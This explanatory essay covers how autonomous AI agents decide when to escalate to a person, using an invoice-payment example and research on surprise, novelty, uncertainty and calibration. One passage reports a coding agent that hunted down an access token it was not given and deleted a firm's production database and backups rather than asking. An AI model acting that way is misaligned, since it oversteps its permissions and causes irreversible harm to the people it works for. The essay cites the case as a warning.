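# Surprise, Novelty and the Decision to Escalate in Autonomous AI Agents

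## What it means for an agent to escalate

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task over many steps, choosing each action based on the results of earlier ones. Most current agents combine a language model with tools such as a web browser, a file system or a payment system. An agent escalates when it stops before an action and passes the decision to a person. Deciding when to escalate is a problem of judgment under uncertainty, and psychologists and statisticians had studied much of it before such agents existed.

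Take an agent that pays a firm's invoices. Bills arrive by email, the agent compares each one with the firm's orders and past payments, and then it sends the money by bank transfer. One morning four items come in:

- A cleaning company that has billed about $2,000 a month for three years asks for $19,000, and no order on file explains it. The amount is surprising, but the supplier and the kind of bill are familiar.
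- A packaging supplier sends its first bill, for $4,000. The purchasing manager told the agent last week to expect it, so the bill is novel without being surprising.
- A court order arrives, freezing all payments to one of the firm's suppliers. The agent has never handled a court order and had no reason to expect one. This is both novel and surprising.
- A courier whose bills run between $800 and $1,200 asks for $1,130, which is neither.

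Surprise here means how strongly an observation conflicts with what the agent expected in that context. Novelty means how little the agent has encountered something before, regardless of what it expected. *Novelty is not surprise*, a study of human decision-making, makes the same distinction. Barto, Mirolli and Baldassarre (2013) caution in *Novelty or Surprise?* that novelty often, perhaps always, brings some surprise, because an agent that encounters something new was presumably predicting something else. The packaging bill is novel without being surprising only because the manager announced it, and even then its payment terms might be a small surprise.

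A careful bookkeeper would ask about three of these items. The $19,000 bill and the court order are obvious. The packaging bill is less so, but the manager gave the agent a name and a price and no bank account, and money sent to the wrong account is hard to get back. Somebody should confirm the account before the first payment. The courier simply gets paid. Two simple rules for stopping each go wrong somewhere:

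| Item | Right action | "Stop when surprised" | "Stop when anything is new" |
|---|---|---|---|
| $19,000 cleaning bill | Ask | Asks | Pays (wrong) |
| First packaging bill | Ask | Pays (wrong) | Asks |
| Court order | Ask | Asks | Asks |
| $1,130 courier bill | Pay | Pays | Pays |

If the agent stopped for either reason, it would handle all four items correctly, but on other days it would ask needless questions. Suppose the firm's warehouse had flooded and the files contained a signed order for $17,000 of extra cleaning. The bill would be just as far from the monthly pattern, but the agent could explain it and pay it.

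### The forms an escalation can take

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) defines escalation as an interruption that sends a decision to a higher authority and suspends the agent's work until that authority responds. The authority may be a person, a more powerful agent or an external workflow. The narrower sense, in which a person decides, is the useful one here because a second program can easily miss what the first one missed.

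The lightest form of escalation is a question. In an example from the *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a support agent finds halfway through a task that a customer has two active orders but has mentioned cancelling only one. It sends a short question with fixed options and a default that applies if nobody answers in time. The default should be chosen carefully. If the invoice agent asks about the $19,000 and nobody answers, the firm pays late if the default is to hold the money, and the money goes out without anyone's explicit approval if the default is to pay.

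An agent can also pause, holding one payment until somebody approves it and perhaps continuing to process the other bills in the meantime. Or it can hand the matter over, which suits the case of the court order. The finance director or a lawyer then takes charge, and needs to know which payments to that supplier have gone out and which are still waiting.

Refusing is slightly different from escalating. An agent that declines to make a payment has abstained, or withheld an action, and it can do that without anyone finding out. The refusal becomes an escalation when a person learns of it and can decide what happens next. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* joins the two steps. The agent declares that it is abstaining and gives a reason, such as insufficient evidence or conflicting policies, and the coordinating software then opens an escalation to the right person or group.

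The timing of an escalation also matters. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, compares the agent to a surgeon, who should decline an operation beforehand rather than stop partway through. Unfinished work can do more harm than either finishing or never starting. This is good advice when the agent can foresee the problem, but often it can't. *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) contains coding and database tasks whose missing or contradictory requirements mostly appear only after the agent has started exploring. An agent that discovers a problem partway through needs a safe way to stop.

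*Agent-Native Applications* (2026) also describes two kinds of review that the agent doesn't start. A rule can halt the work for review at points fixed in advance, or an orchestrator (software that coordinates several agents) can halt it when it detects odd behavior or mounting costs. A rule that holds every payment above $10,000 would catch the cleaning bill however badly the agent had reasoned about it. Rules would catch the court order only if someone had thought of court orders when writing them. For cases the rules don't anticipate, the firm depends on the agent's own judgment.

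### Two ways to be wrong

An agent can err by escalating when it should have gone ahead, which is a false alarm, or by acting when it should have escalated, which is a missed escalation. Developers worry about both. Anthropic says that needless check-ins on simple tasks make Claude annoying and less useful, and that Claude should not cause severe or irreversible harm even on request. In explaining its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, OpenAI says it expects agents to fill in unstated details themselves while carefully controlling their side effects in the real world.

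When most cases are ordinary, even a fairly accurate agent can raise more false alarms than real ones. Suppose the firm receives 1,000 bills a month and 20 of them need a person. An agent that catches 18 of the 20 and wrongly stops at only 5% of the other 980 will send 67 questions. Of these, 49 are false alarms, so the person answering them will find nearly three in four pointless.

Missed escalations are harder to see than false alarms. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) point out in *Act or Escalate?* that every tool call or committed change includes a decision not to ask. A false alarm reaches someone's inbox, but a missed escalation looks like ordinary work until damage appears, and sometimes none does. If the agent pays the $19,000 without asking and the bill turns out to be genuine, it has still missed an escalation, because nothing it had on file justified the payment. Trinh and colleagues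 criticize existing coding benchmarks for giving an agent that correctly guesses a missing requirement the same score as one that asked.

Both errors have become more harmful in 2026, as people leave agents to work alone for longer. An Anthropic guide to long-running tasks includes a script that reserves a machine for 48 hours, during which the user can close the laptop and check progress now and then. A needless question on the first evening may leave the agent idle until morning, and failing to ask a necessary one can do far more damage. *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026) describes an April 24 incident at PocketOS, a car rental platform. A coding agent on a routine job in a staging environment (a copy of the system for testing) ran into a mismatch in its login credentials. It searched for an access token instead of stopping to ask, found one in an unrelated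 file, and deleted a storage volume, destroying the company's production database and its backups.

### When a stated probability can be trusted

Whether to ask often turns on a number: how likely is it that paying this bill is right? The number helps only if it is calibrated, which means that stated probabilities agree with observed frequencies. Of the bills that the agent puts at 80%, 80% should turn out to be right. Here are invented results for two agents that each rated 300 bills:

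| Stated probability that the bill is right | Bills | Actually right, agent A | Actually right, agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 100 | 70 | 90 |
| 80% | 100 | 80 | 80 |
| 90% | 100 | 90 | 70 |
| Average: 80% | 300 | 240 | 240 |

The two agents look the same on average, but only agent A is calibrated. If the firm told agent B to ask whenever its probability fell below 75%, B would ask about the bills that were most often right and pay the ones that were most often wrong.

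Something similar happens with real models. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju had language models predict decisions, such as whether a lender approved a loan, and inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from how often it escalated. For GPT-5-mini, a small and now older OpenAI model, the estimate averaged 80%, close to the actual accuracy of 78%, but only because errors in different groups of cases cancelled out. Within single groups, the estimate ranged from 38 points too low, on some loan applications, to 27 points too high, on some judgments about whether a Wikipedia comment was toxic.

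Calibration isn't enough, either. An agent that gave each of the 300 bills a confidence score of 80% would be perfectly calibrated overall, but that score would be useless for deciding which bills to ask about.

### Measuring unexpectedness

Probabilities can also measure how unexpected an event is. If the agent gave an event probability *p* and the event then happens, the usual score is −log *p*, which Barto and colleagues, following Tribus, call surprisal. With base-2 logarithms, the unit is the bit. An event the agent considered certain scores 0 bits, one with probability 1/2 scores 1 bit, and one with probability 1/1,024 scores 10 bits.

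A logarithmic score separates rare events more clearly than the raw probability does. Probabilities of one in a thousand and one in a million differ by less than 0.001, about the same as the difference between 50% and 50.1%, although the one-in-a-million event is a thousand times less likely. On the logarithmic scale, the two rare events are about 10 bits apart and the two common ones are almost equal. Logarithms also turn multiplication into addition, which makes it easy to combine evidence. Suppose the agent gives a probability of 1/1,024 to a bill as large as the cleaning company's and 1/64 to a change in a supplier's bank account. If the two are independent, the probability of both is 1/65,536, and their scores of 10 bits and 6 bits add up to 16.

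The inflated bill and the changed account may well not be independent, since a fraudster would make both changes at the same time. That makes the pair less improbable than the sum suggests but also more worrying, so how unexpected something is doesn't measure how dangerous it is.

The agent should also score a range of amounts instead of the exact one. Any exact amount is improbable, including $1,130.42 from the courier, so the agent should score the chance of a bill at least that far from the courier's usual amount. The score also depends on accurate probabilities. An agent that gives one chance in 1,024 to something that happens every month will raise a false alarm every month.

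### From the signal to the person who answers

The agent starts with a signal of about 10 bits for the cleaning bill and a count of zero past payments for the packaging supplier. Neither number is enough to decide what to do, because a typing error, a fraud and a flooded warehouse could all produce the same $19,000. The agent has to infer the cause, though sometimes it can look it up. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) considers purchasing agents that lack a specification that may or may not appear in earlier orders. Searching spares the manager a question, but it takes time, and in their model the chance of success stays the same or falls after each failed search. At some point the agent should stop searching and ask.

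The escalation threshold is the value of a score at which an agent stops acting and escalates. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) offers a simple rule: escalate if the probability of success is below a set level, if the action is irreversible, or if it costs more than the agent may spend alone. Because the guide counts purchases as irreversible, an invoice agent that followed this rule to the letter would seek approval for every bill, including the courier's $1,130, and would do little more than fill in payment forms. Setting a workable threshold requires weighing the likelihood and damage of a wrong action against the time a person would spend reviewing it.

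The person an agent escalates to may have other agents to look after. Wang and colleagues model one person who is available only now and then and can answer one question at a time, and they show that an agent can't decide whether to ask from its own uncertainty alone. An agent with other work to do can do better by asking early, since the answer may arrive while it is still busy. Which question the person should answer first depends on what else is in the queue. A reasonable query from an invoice agent about a $4,000 packaging bill can still delay a more urgent one from the agent that orders the firm's supplies.

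## Surprise, novelty and uncertainty as separate quantities

The invoice agent needs a prediction to score how surprising the cleaning bill is, and a record it can search to count past payments to the packaging supplier. Barto and colleagues distinguish surprise from novelty on this basis. An agent detects surprise by comparing an observation with an expectation, and novelty by checking the observation against memory. Expectations also come from past experience, but an agent can check one without going back through that experience. A driver who has just pressed the unlock button is surprised to find the car door locked, even though locked car doors are familiar.

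Suppose a cleaning company's usual $2,000 bill arrives twice in one week. The supplier, amount and bank account all match dozens of earlier payments, so a search of the agent's memory finds nothing unusual. To catch the duplicate, the agent needs to predict when the next bill is due.

Researchers often confuse surprise with novelty. In "oddball" experiments, people hear a long run of identical tones and then a different sound, such as a cow's moo. Neuroscientists have called the brain's reaction a response to "contextual novelty". Barto and colleagues object that the listeners had all heard a moo before but didn't expect one there.

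Novelty also comes in degrees. The psychologist Daniel Berlyne, whose work Barto and colleagues draw on, distinguished things never encountered before from things not encountered for some minutes or days, and new features from new combinations of old ones. The court order in the invoice example is mostly a new combination. The agent has handled PDF files, legal language and this supplier's name many times, but never together in a document that forbids a payment.

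### The formulas

The common measures use some of the same quantities. Let *y* be the observation and *x* its context, such as the supplier, the date or the agent's own last action. *P*(*y* given *x*) is the probability the agent assigned to *y* before observing it. The agent also has beliefs about which rules produce its observations, and it assigns rule θ probability *b*(θ) before the observation and *b*′(θ) afterwards. *P*₀ is the probability the agent would have assigned to *y* if it had gone back to its starting beliefs. For novelty, *n* is the number of times the agent has met a state (a situation it can be in), *t* is its total number of observations and *K* is the number of possible states.

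| Quantity | Formula | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Shannon surprise | −log *P*(*y* given *x*) | How improbable the observation was in its context |
| Bayesian surprise | Sum over θ of *b*(θ) log [*b*(θ) / *b*′(θ)] | How far the observation moved the agent's beliefs |
| Bayes factor surprise | *P*₀(*y* given *x*) / *P*(*y* given *x*) | How much better the starting beliefs would have predicted it |
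| Novelty | −log [(*n* + 1) / (*t* + *K*)] | How rarely the agent has met this state |

Shannon surprise is the surprisal from the previous section, with the context written explicitly. Natural logarithms give results in nats instead of bits, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

Bayesian surprise is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. It can differ sharply from Shannon surprise. Suppose the agent thinks the packaging supplier is equally likely to bill monthly or per delivery. A second bill arrives after one week, which has probability 0.1 under the first rule and 0.9 under the second. The overall probability is 0.5, so the Shannon surprise is only 0.7 nats, but the agent's belief in billing per delivery rises from 50% to 90%, a Bayesian surprise of 0.5 nats. Now suppose the bill arrives with a coffee stain over the total,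 which has one chance in 1,000 under either rule. The Shannon surprise is 6.9 nats and the Bayesian surprise is zero, because the stain is no evidence about how often the supplier bills. Barto and colleagues discuss a case of the same form and leave open which measure is closer to what produces surprise in animals.

Bayes factor surprise is a ratio used to detect change. Suppose that after three years of experience, the agent gives a $19,000 cleaning bill a probability of 1/1,024, while an agent that knew nothing about this company would have given it 1/64. The second probability divided by the first is 16, which is some evidence that the old pattern no longer holds. If both probabilities were 1/1,024, the ratio would be 1, and forgetting the past would not have helped the agent predict the bill.

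Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner (2022), in *A taxonomy of surprise definitions*, show how this ratio should affect learning when the rules may change abruptly. The ideal learner mixes two sets of beliefs, one that adds the new observation to everything learned so far and one that adds it only to the starting beliefs. The weight on the second set is *mS*/(1 + *mS*), where *S* is the Bayes factor surprise and *m* is the prior odds of a change. If the learner's prior probability of a change was 1%, an *S* of 16 would raise the weight from 1% to about 14%.

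Adding 1 and *K* in the novelty formula is equivalent to assuming that the agent had met every state once before the start. Without these terms, a state the agent had never met would have infinite novelty.

### Where the definitions of surprise come apart

Modirshanechi and colleagues collect 18 definitions of surprise from psychology, neuroscience and machine learning, and begin with a homely example. Someone who expected a warm morning opens the curtains on fresh snow. Is this surprising because the prediction was wrong, or because the person must now trust the weather forecast less? The researchers sort the definitions into four kinds according to what they measure:

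- a mismatch between the prediction and the observation (Shannon surprise is one of these)
- the probability that the environment has changed (Bayes factor surprise)
- the size of the change in beliefs (Bayesian surprise)
- a mismatch corrected for confidence, since a wrong prediction should be more surprising to an agent that was sure of it

Modirshanechi and colleagues call two measures indistinguishable if one always rises when the other does. Some of the 18 measures are related in this way, including Shannon surprise and the "state prediction error", which is 1 − *p*. For an agent that escalates above a threshold, the choice between these two makes no difference, because any threshold on one has an exact equivalent on the other.

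Other pairs of measures can rank the same two observations in opposite orders. Suppose two observations are equally improbable under what the agent has learned, but only the first would be normal after a change of regime. If the agent allows for such changes when it predicts, the first observation has the lower Shannon surprise, because a possible change makes it more probable. But it has the higher Bayes factor surprise, because it is stronger evidence of a change. The choice of measure therefore affects which observation the agent would report first.

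When the starting beliefs make every observation equally likely, Bayes factor surprise is a constant divided by *p* and ranks events in the same order as Shannon surprise. Modirshanechi and colleagues count 11 of the 13 kinds of experiment they tabulate as meeting this condition, so much of the published evidence for "surprise" can't be used to distinguish the two measures.

*Mutual Information Surprise* (2025), a paper on autonomous systems, argues that Shannon surprise conflates probability with knowledge gain. It also argues that Bayesian surprise suffers from growing "stubbornness", meaning that each new observation moves the agent's beliefs less as evidence accumulates. The paper warns that the boundaries between the categories are loose and that Shannon and Bayesian measures often behave alike in practice.

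Any definition of surprise based on low probability has to explain why many improbable facts are not surprising. *What Makes Something Surprising?* uses the example of its own abstract, which contains exactly 190 words. Readers had no reason to expect that number, but it doesn't surprise them. The paper argues that a surprising fact must also be significant in some way. Barto and colleagues describe an older attempt by Günther Palm, who compared two equally improbable lottery draws, 1-2-3-4-5-6 and 5-11-19-26-34-41, of which only the first is startling. Palm scored the probability of getting any result that fits the same description, and very few draws fit "the first six numbers". This is a reason to score a range of bill amounts instead of the exact amount, but someone still has to choose the descriptions that matter to the firm.

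### Novelty and surprise in one worked example

Take an agent that moves among 11 states and has made 100 observations. A state it has never visited has a novelty of −ln(1/111), or about 4.7. A state it has visited 40 times has a novelty of −ln(41/111), or about 1.0. Surprise depends instead on how the agent got there. If it reached the familiar state by a step to which it had given a probability of 0.01, the Shannon surprise is −ln 0.01, or about 4.6. With starting beliefs that give every state a probability of 1/11, the four possible combinations look like this:

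| Event | Novelty | Shannon surprise | Bayes factor surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never visited, reached by an action the agent had never tried | 4.7 | 2.4 | 1.0 |
| Visited 40 times, reached by a step given probability 0.01 | 1.0 | 4.6 | 9.1 |
| Visited 40 times, reached by a step given probability 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Never visited, reached by a step given probability 0.9 | 4.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

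An agent that recorded only the larger of novelty and Shannon surprise would score the first two events at 4.7 and 4.6 and treat them almost identically. But the first event requires the agent to find out what the place is, while the second requires it to find out why a familiar place has appeared here.

An agent that learned only by counting could never produce the last row, because it would have no grounds for giving a probability of 0.9 to a state it had never seen. Someone has to tell the agent to expect that state, as the purchasing manager did with the packaging bill, or the agent has to infer it. The first row is more usual, and its surprise is a moderate 2.4 because the agent had no idea what the action would do.

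### An experiment with both signals

Xu and colleagues, in *Novelty is not surprise* (2021), used these formulas to explain how people search. Fourteen people joined the experiment, and two quit. Each participant saw an image on a screen with four gray disks below it, and clicking a disk brought up another image. There were ten ordinary images and one goal image, and the task was to find the shortest path to the goal. The participants had seen all the images beforehand but did not know how the disks connected them.

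The layout made the goal hard to reach. Seven of the images formed a path to it. At each of these, one disk led forward, one did nothing, and two led to one of three "trap" images. From a trap, three disks led to the same trap or another one, and the fourth led back to the start of the path. A person clicking at random would have needed about 10,000 clicks to reach the goal. The participants needed between 34 and 214 clicks the first time, 118 on average, although they got no sign along the way that they were getting closer. In the next four rounds they needed fewer than 20.

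After the fifth round, the researchers swapped two images on the path without telling anyone. The participants then took 68 clicks on average to find the goal, more than in the round before but fewer than in the first. They kept the habits that still worked, such as escaping from traps, and quickly changed what they did at the swapped images.

To find out what drove these choices, Xu and colleagues built a learning model called SurNoR (surprise, novelty and reward). It treats novelty as a kind of reward, so it favors rarely seen images and actions that lead to them a few steps later. It also keeps a world model, which estimates which image will follow each action, and learns faster when an observation conflicts with those estimates. The researchers compared SurNoR with 11 other models and with random choice. Some of the other models learned at a constant rate. Others explored by seeking uncertain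 outcomes or by starting with overly high estimates of the reward from every action. SurNoR explained the choices best by a wide margin.

Novelty and surprise mattered at different times. In the first round, models that sought novelty did better than those that explored in other ways. SurNoR predicted 51% of individual clicks, compared with 46% for the best uncertainty-seeking model, 36% for the best model with inflated hopes and 25% for chance. This makes sense because people kept falling into the traps, so the traps soon became familiar while the images near the goal remained rare. Surprise became important after the swap, when models with a constant learning rate adapted too slowly to match the participants. In the fitted model, the learning rate was 0.06 after an expected event and more than eight times as high after a very surprising one.

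The participants seem to have used their world model mainly to notice when something was wrong. Their choices fitted learned habits better than forward planning, and surprise also sped up the learning of those habits. An invoice agent could work similarly, paying ordinary bills by routine and using a prediction of each bill only to decide when the routine no longer applies.

Xu and colleagues defend their small sample of 12 people by simulating 12 participants from SurNoR three times, with their method identifying the right model each time. This shows that the comparison can work with 12 people who behave like the model, but not that another 12 people would behave the same way. The design also favored novelty-seeking, because avoiding familiar images was a good way out of the traps. Modirshanechi (2024), in *Seeking the new, learning from the unexpected*, tested this by adding random transitions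 that made novelty-seeking a poor strategy, and found that it still described people's exploration best.

Defining novelty by counts is a more serious limit for anyone building an agent. All the images were familiar from the start, so the experiment measured how people respond to rare things, not to things they had never seen. Counts also leave out similarity. A first bill from a new courier and a first court order would both have a count of zero, although the bill looks like hundreds of others. Modirshanechi, Becker and colleagues (2023), in *Surprise and novelty in the brain*, suggest replacing the count with a familiarity score that can take similarity into account. Such a score needs a measure of similarity, and a poor measure could make a forged bill look familiar because it copies a real bill.

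People in these experiments approach what is new, whereas the invoice agent is supposed to stop when it encounters something new. The experiment supports treating novelty and surprise as separate signals, but it doesn't show what an agent should do with them when a mistake costs $19,000 rather than just requiring a few extra clicks.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

Uncertainty exists before an observation, and surprise measures how unexpected the observation turns out to be. *Information Theoretic Characterization of Uncertainty Distinguishes Surprise From Accuracy Signals* (Loued-Khenissi and Preuschoff, 2020) separates the two with a card game. Players bet on whether the second of two cards, drawn from a deck numbered one to ten, will be higher or lower than the first. If the first card is a 5, four of the remaining cards are lower and five are higher. The player is about as uncertain as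 possible, with an entropy (expected surprise) of 0.99 bits, and neither result is very surprising. If the first card is a 9, only the 10 is higher. Uncertainty falls to 0.50 bits, but drawing the 10 would produce 3.2 bits of surprise, so the largest surprises in this game occur when the player has good reason to feel sure.

No amount of study would help a player predict that second card. This kind of uncertainty is called aleatoric and comes from randomness in the process itself. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, so more information could reduce it. Gao and Sloutsky (2025), in *Perceptual Novelty Drives Early Exploration in a Bottom‐Up Manner*, illustrate the two with a die and a work of fiction. Rolling a die repeatedly doesn't improve the prediction of the next roll, but a reader who doesn't know how a story ends can find out by reading it.

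A slot machine involves both kinds of uncertainty. A Beta distribution is a common way to represent what a player knows about the machine's chance of paying out. It is a curve over all the chances from 0 to 1, and it narrows as results come in. If the player starts with no knowledge, the variance of this curve is 0.05 after one win and one loss. After 50 wins and 50 losses it is 0.0024, about a twentieth as much. The player then has little epistemic uncertainty left, but the next pull is still about as likely to win as to lose.

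This difference matters for an agent that can ask a person. The courier's next bill could be anywhere between $800 and $1,200, and asking the finance director for the exact figure would be pointless because the director doesn't know either. But somebody at the firm can find out whether the cleaning company really did $17,000 of extra work. A person may still want to decide whether the firm should take a gamble, but that is a decision about risk, and explanation won't make the gamble more predictable.

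Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty both differ from novelty. If a supplier the agent has dealt with for three years writes that its bank account has changed, the supplier is familiar, but epistemic uncertainty is high because the agent doesn't know whether the letter is genuine. A new supplier with a signed contract, a fixed price and a verified account is novel, but the agent has little left to find out. Aleatoric uncertainty is even less related to novelty, since a gambler can play the same roulette wheel for decades and still be unable to predict it.

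### Whether people tell novelty from uncertainty

In everyday life, novelty and uncertainty usually occur together, because people tend to know least about what they have just encountered. Cockburn, Man and colleagues (2021), in *Novelty and uncertainty interact to regulate the balance between exploration and exploitation*, separated them by having players visit a series of imaginary casinos. Each casino had five slot machines, three familiar from earlier casinos and two new. The odds were reset in each casino, so a player could recognize a machine without knowing how often it would pay.

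When two machines had paid about equally well, the 32 players favored new machines and avoided uncertain ones. The gap grew over the roughly 20 rounds in each casino. Uncertain machines became less attractive as the end approached, which is sensible because players had less time to use what they learned. New machines became more attractive, which is harder to justify. A second group of 79 people also broadly sought novelty and avoided uncertainty. Cockburn and colleagues conclude that novelty makes people more hopeful about an option and weakens the effect of uncertainty on their choice. If that is right, people are a questionable model for a cautious agent, because they give less weight to uncertainty when an option is new and they know least about it.

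Gao and Sloutsky object that a new option in such tasks still carries epistemic uncertainty, because participants haven't yet seen its reward. In their own task, participants chose among cartoon animals on colored squares, and one option showed a different animal and color every time. The crucial condition removed the uncertainty by showing the number of coins behind each option before the choice. Four-year-olds still mostly chose the changing option, even though it gave the fewest coins, while older children and adults did not. The four-year-olds also lost interest when they could anticipate something new but not see it, which suggests that the sight of it captured their attention.

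This is the clearest separation of novelty and uncertainty. Novelty can drive choices without any uncertainty, but in this task it did so only in children whose self-control was still developing, while adults chose the coins.

*Human exploration strategically balances approaching and avoiding uncertainty* separates uncertainty from novelty, measured as a count of past encounters. In the experiment, 194 people explored four tables, each with two decks of colored cards, to learn which deck on each table held more of a given color. They earned money only in a test at the end, so their only incentive while exploring was to learn. On each turn they chose between two of the tables. They tended to pick the one they had visited more, because they kept returning to tables that were hard to figure out and about which they were still uncertain. If they had been seeking novelty, they would have picked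 the table they had visited less.

Participants mostly chose the table they were less sure about, which is the efficient way to learn. But when their combined uncertainty about the two tables passed about 1.28 nats, which happened on about a fifth of turns, they switched to the table they knew better. These choices were faster and brought in less information, but they didn't measurably harm learning. The researchers attribute the switch to people rationing limited memory and attention. A software agent has different limits, and if it learned this habit by imitating people, it might choose what it already knew just when asking a question would be most useful.

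### Evidence from the brain

If novelty and surprise are separate quantities, the brain might respond to them separately. *The Neural Blueprint of Novelty* (Wong, Sesso and colleagues, 2026) combines data from 66 brain-imaging experiments on a total of 1,771 people. In some experiments, people judged whether an item was new. In others, new or deviant items appeared while people were doing something else. Both types of task activated a shared network that included parts of the frontal lobes as well as the medial temporal lobes, which contain the hippocampus and are important for memory.

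Wong and colleagues think this pattern fits a system that registers mismatches with expectation better than it fits a module devoted to novelty. Standard novelty tasks rarely isolate novelty from surprise, because the new items are usually unexpected as well. Averaging 66 experiments can't separate the two signals, since most of the experiments mixed them.

Experiments designed to separate these quantities have had more success. Xu and colleagues placed electrodes on the scalps of ten participants and recorded a response related to novelty from about 200 milliseconds after an image appeared and one related to surprise at about 300 milliseconds. Around 300 milliseconds, novelty and surprise each explained part of the signal that the other didn't. Modirshanechi, Becker and colleagues describe more direct evidence from mice, in which Homann and others studied a group of neurons in the visual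 cortex. These neurons responded strongly to new images but not to familiar images that broke a predictable sequence, so they, at least, were responding to unfamiliarity and not to violated expectations. Loued-Khenissi and Preuschoff scanned 29 people during the card game and found that uncertainty before the second card and surprise after it were associated with activity in different brain regions.

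### Is novelty just surprise without the context?

One objection to treating novelty and Shannon surprise as separate quantities is that both are the negative logarithm of a probability. If the agent ignores context and predicts each state only from how often it has occurred, the two formulas are identical. On this view, novelty is only surprise under a cruder model, and an agent with a good measure of surprise doesn't need a separate measure of novelty.

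Xu and colleagues distinguish surprise from novelty in two ways. The first is that surprise applies to transitions and novelty to states, though they concede that if this were the only difference, one could call the two essentially the same. The second is that they rest on different records. Novelty uses the full count of past encounters, while surprise uses a world model that discards old counts when something very unexpected happens. Suppose a state has come up 400 times in 1,000 observations among 11 states, and then the environment changes so that it stops appearing. After another 100 observations, its novelty has risen only from 0.92 to 1.02. The transition that used to lead to it can change from expected to surprising almost at once, because a single very unexpected event may make the model discard most of its evidence for the old pattern. Modirshanechi and colleagues turn this into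 a general rule that a measure of surprise must depend on the context and a measure of novelty must not.

Barto and colleagues go further and argue that low probability is not the same as novelty. An event that happened once, years ago, may be very unlikely to happen again but still be instantly recognizable if it does. Assigning a probability also requires a list of possible events. An agent can assign a low probability to a large cleaning bill because it has a category for cleaning bills, but it may have no category for court orders before the first one arrives.

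The objection is correct about the counting formula, but it doesn't show that an agent can do without a separate measure of novelty. A better world model uses more context, and the more context it uses, the less its surprise reflects how much experience the agent has had. After the manager's announcement, for example, the packaging bill produces almost no surprise, but the agent has still never paid that supplier.

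## Telling noise from a lasting change, and a change from a new kind of situation

When the $19,000 cleaning bill arrives, a high surprise score shows that the bill doesn't fit what the agent expected, but gives no hint why. The amount may be a chance variation. The company may have changed what it charges for good. Or something may be going on that the agent has no model for. These explanations lead to different forecasts for the next bill:

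| Explanation | Next month's bill | What the agent should learn |
|---|---|---|
| Chance variation (someone typed an extra zero in $1,900) | About $2,000 | Almost nothing about the usual amount |
| Lasting change (the contract now covers more buildings) | About $19,000 | The old estimate is out of date |
| Situation with no model (a fraudster controls the supplier's email) | Unknown | The old estimate still holds for genuine bills, and this case needs its own record |

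Choosing the wrong explanation also causes problems with later bills. If the agent mistakes a fraudulent bill for a price rise, it will expect $19,000 from then on, and the next fraudulent bill won't surprise it. If it mistakes a real price rise for noise, it will keep stopping at every bill from this supplier.

### Expected and unexpected uncertainty

In *Uncertainty, Neuromodulation, and Attention*, Yu and Dayan (2005) made an early and influential distinction between noise and change. Expected uncertainty comes from the known unreliability of a prediction in a familiar setting. Unexpected uncertainty arises when the setting changes so much that observations strongly violate expectations. Someone who watches the weather forecast every day knows it is sometimes wrong and allows for that. If the forecasts suddenly become much worse, perhaps because El Niño has set in, the viewer should look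 for another source.

Yu and Dayan worked out the consequences in a simulated task. Several colored arrows point left or right, and then a light comes on at one side. One color, say blue, usually points to the side where the light will appear, while the others point at random. Occasionally, the experimenter changes which color is predictive, without warning. When the blue arrow points to the wrong side, it may be an ordinary miss, or the predictive color may have changed.

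Let *m* be the blue arrow's usual miss rate, and let *d* be the probability, just before the miss, that blue no longer counts. A miss has probability *m* if blue still counts and 0.5 if it doesn't, because a meaningless arrow is wrong half the time. A change is therefore the likelier explanation when 0.5*d* is greater than *m*(1 − *d*), which is the same as:

*d* > *m* / (0.5 + *m*)

If blue normally misses 1% of the time, a 2% prior probability of a change is enough for a single miss to make a change more likely than not. If blue normally misses 30% of the time, the prior probability has to be above 37.5%.

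Yu and Dayan propose that the brain uses the chemical messengers acetylcholine to track expected uncertainty and norepinephrine to track unexpected uncertainty. When they halved the norepinephrine signal in their simulation, the model kept relying on the old color, detecting one change late and missing another. When they halved the acetylcholine signal, the model underestimated the ordinary miss rate and kept detecting changes that hadn't happened. An agent that underestimated ordinary noise in this way would raise false alarms even if its assumptions about change were sound.

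Yu and Dayan admit that the line between expected and unexpected uncertainty is blurred. A forecaster who has lived through several El Niños can build them into a larger model, so that a spell of bad forecasts is no longer entirely unexpected. Expected uncertainty isn't quite the same as aleatoric uncertainty, because Yu and Dayan use the term for ignorance that experience would reduce as well as for randomness that it wouldn't.

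### Why the same error can call for more learning or less

Later work mostly uses the terms stochasticity, for random variation around a stable average, and volatility, for how fast the average itself changes. *Expecting the unexpected* (Topel, Ma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a teenager whose friend is usually good company but is sometimes in a bad mood. One unpleasant afternoon gives the teenager little reason to change what they expect of the friend, but if the friend has joined a more popular group and is now often unfriendly, the old expectation is out of date.

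Piray and Daw (2021), in *A model for learning based on the joint estimation of stochasticity*, start from the Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a quantity that drifts and that the agent can observe only through noise. After each observation, the agent moves its estimate by a fraction α of the prediction error, the gap between what it observed and what it expected. This fraction is the learning rate:

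α = (*w* + *v*) / (*w* + *v* + *s*)

Here *w* is the agent's remaining uncertainty about the true value, *v* is the volatility and *s* is the stochasticity, all expressed as variances. The learning rate rises with volatility, because old observations go out of date sooner, and falls with stochasticity, because each new observation is less informative.

Suppose the agent expects $1,000 from each of two couriers and both send bills for $1,200. One courier's prices are noisy and the other's drift:

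| Courier | *w* | *v* | *s* | Learning rate | New forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy | 1,000 | 1,000 | 8,000 | 0.2 | $1,040 |
| Drifting | 1,000 | 7,000 | 2,000 | 0.8 | $1,160 |

The sum *w* + *v* + *s* is the variance of the agent's prediction. It is 10,000 in both cases, a standard deviation of $100, so both bills are two standard deviations above the forecast and have the same Shannon surprise. But the agent should raise its forecast four times as much for the drifting courier.

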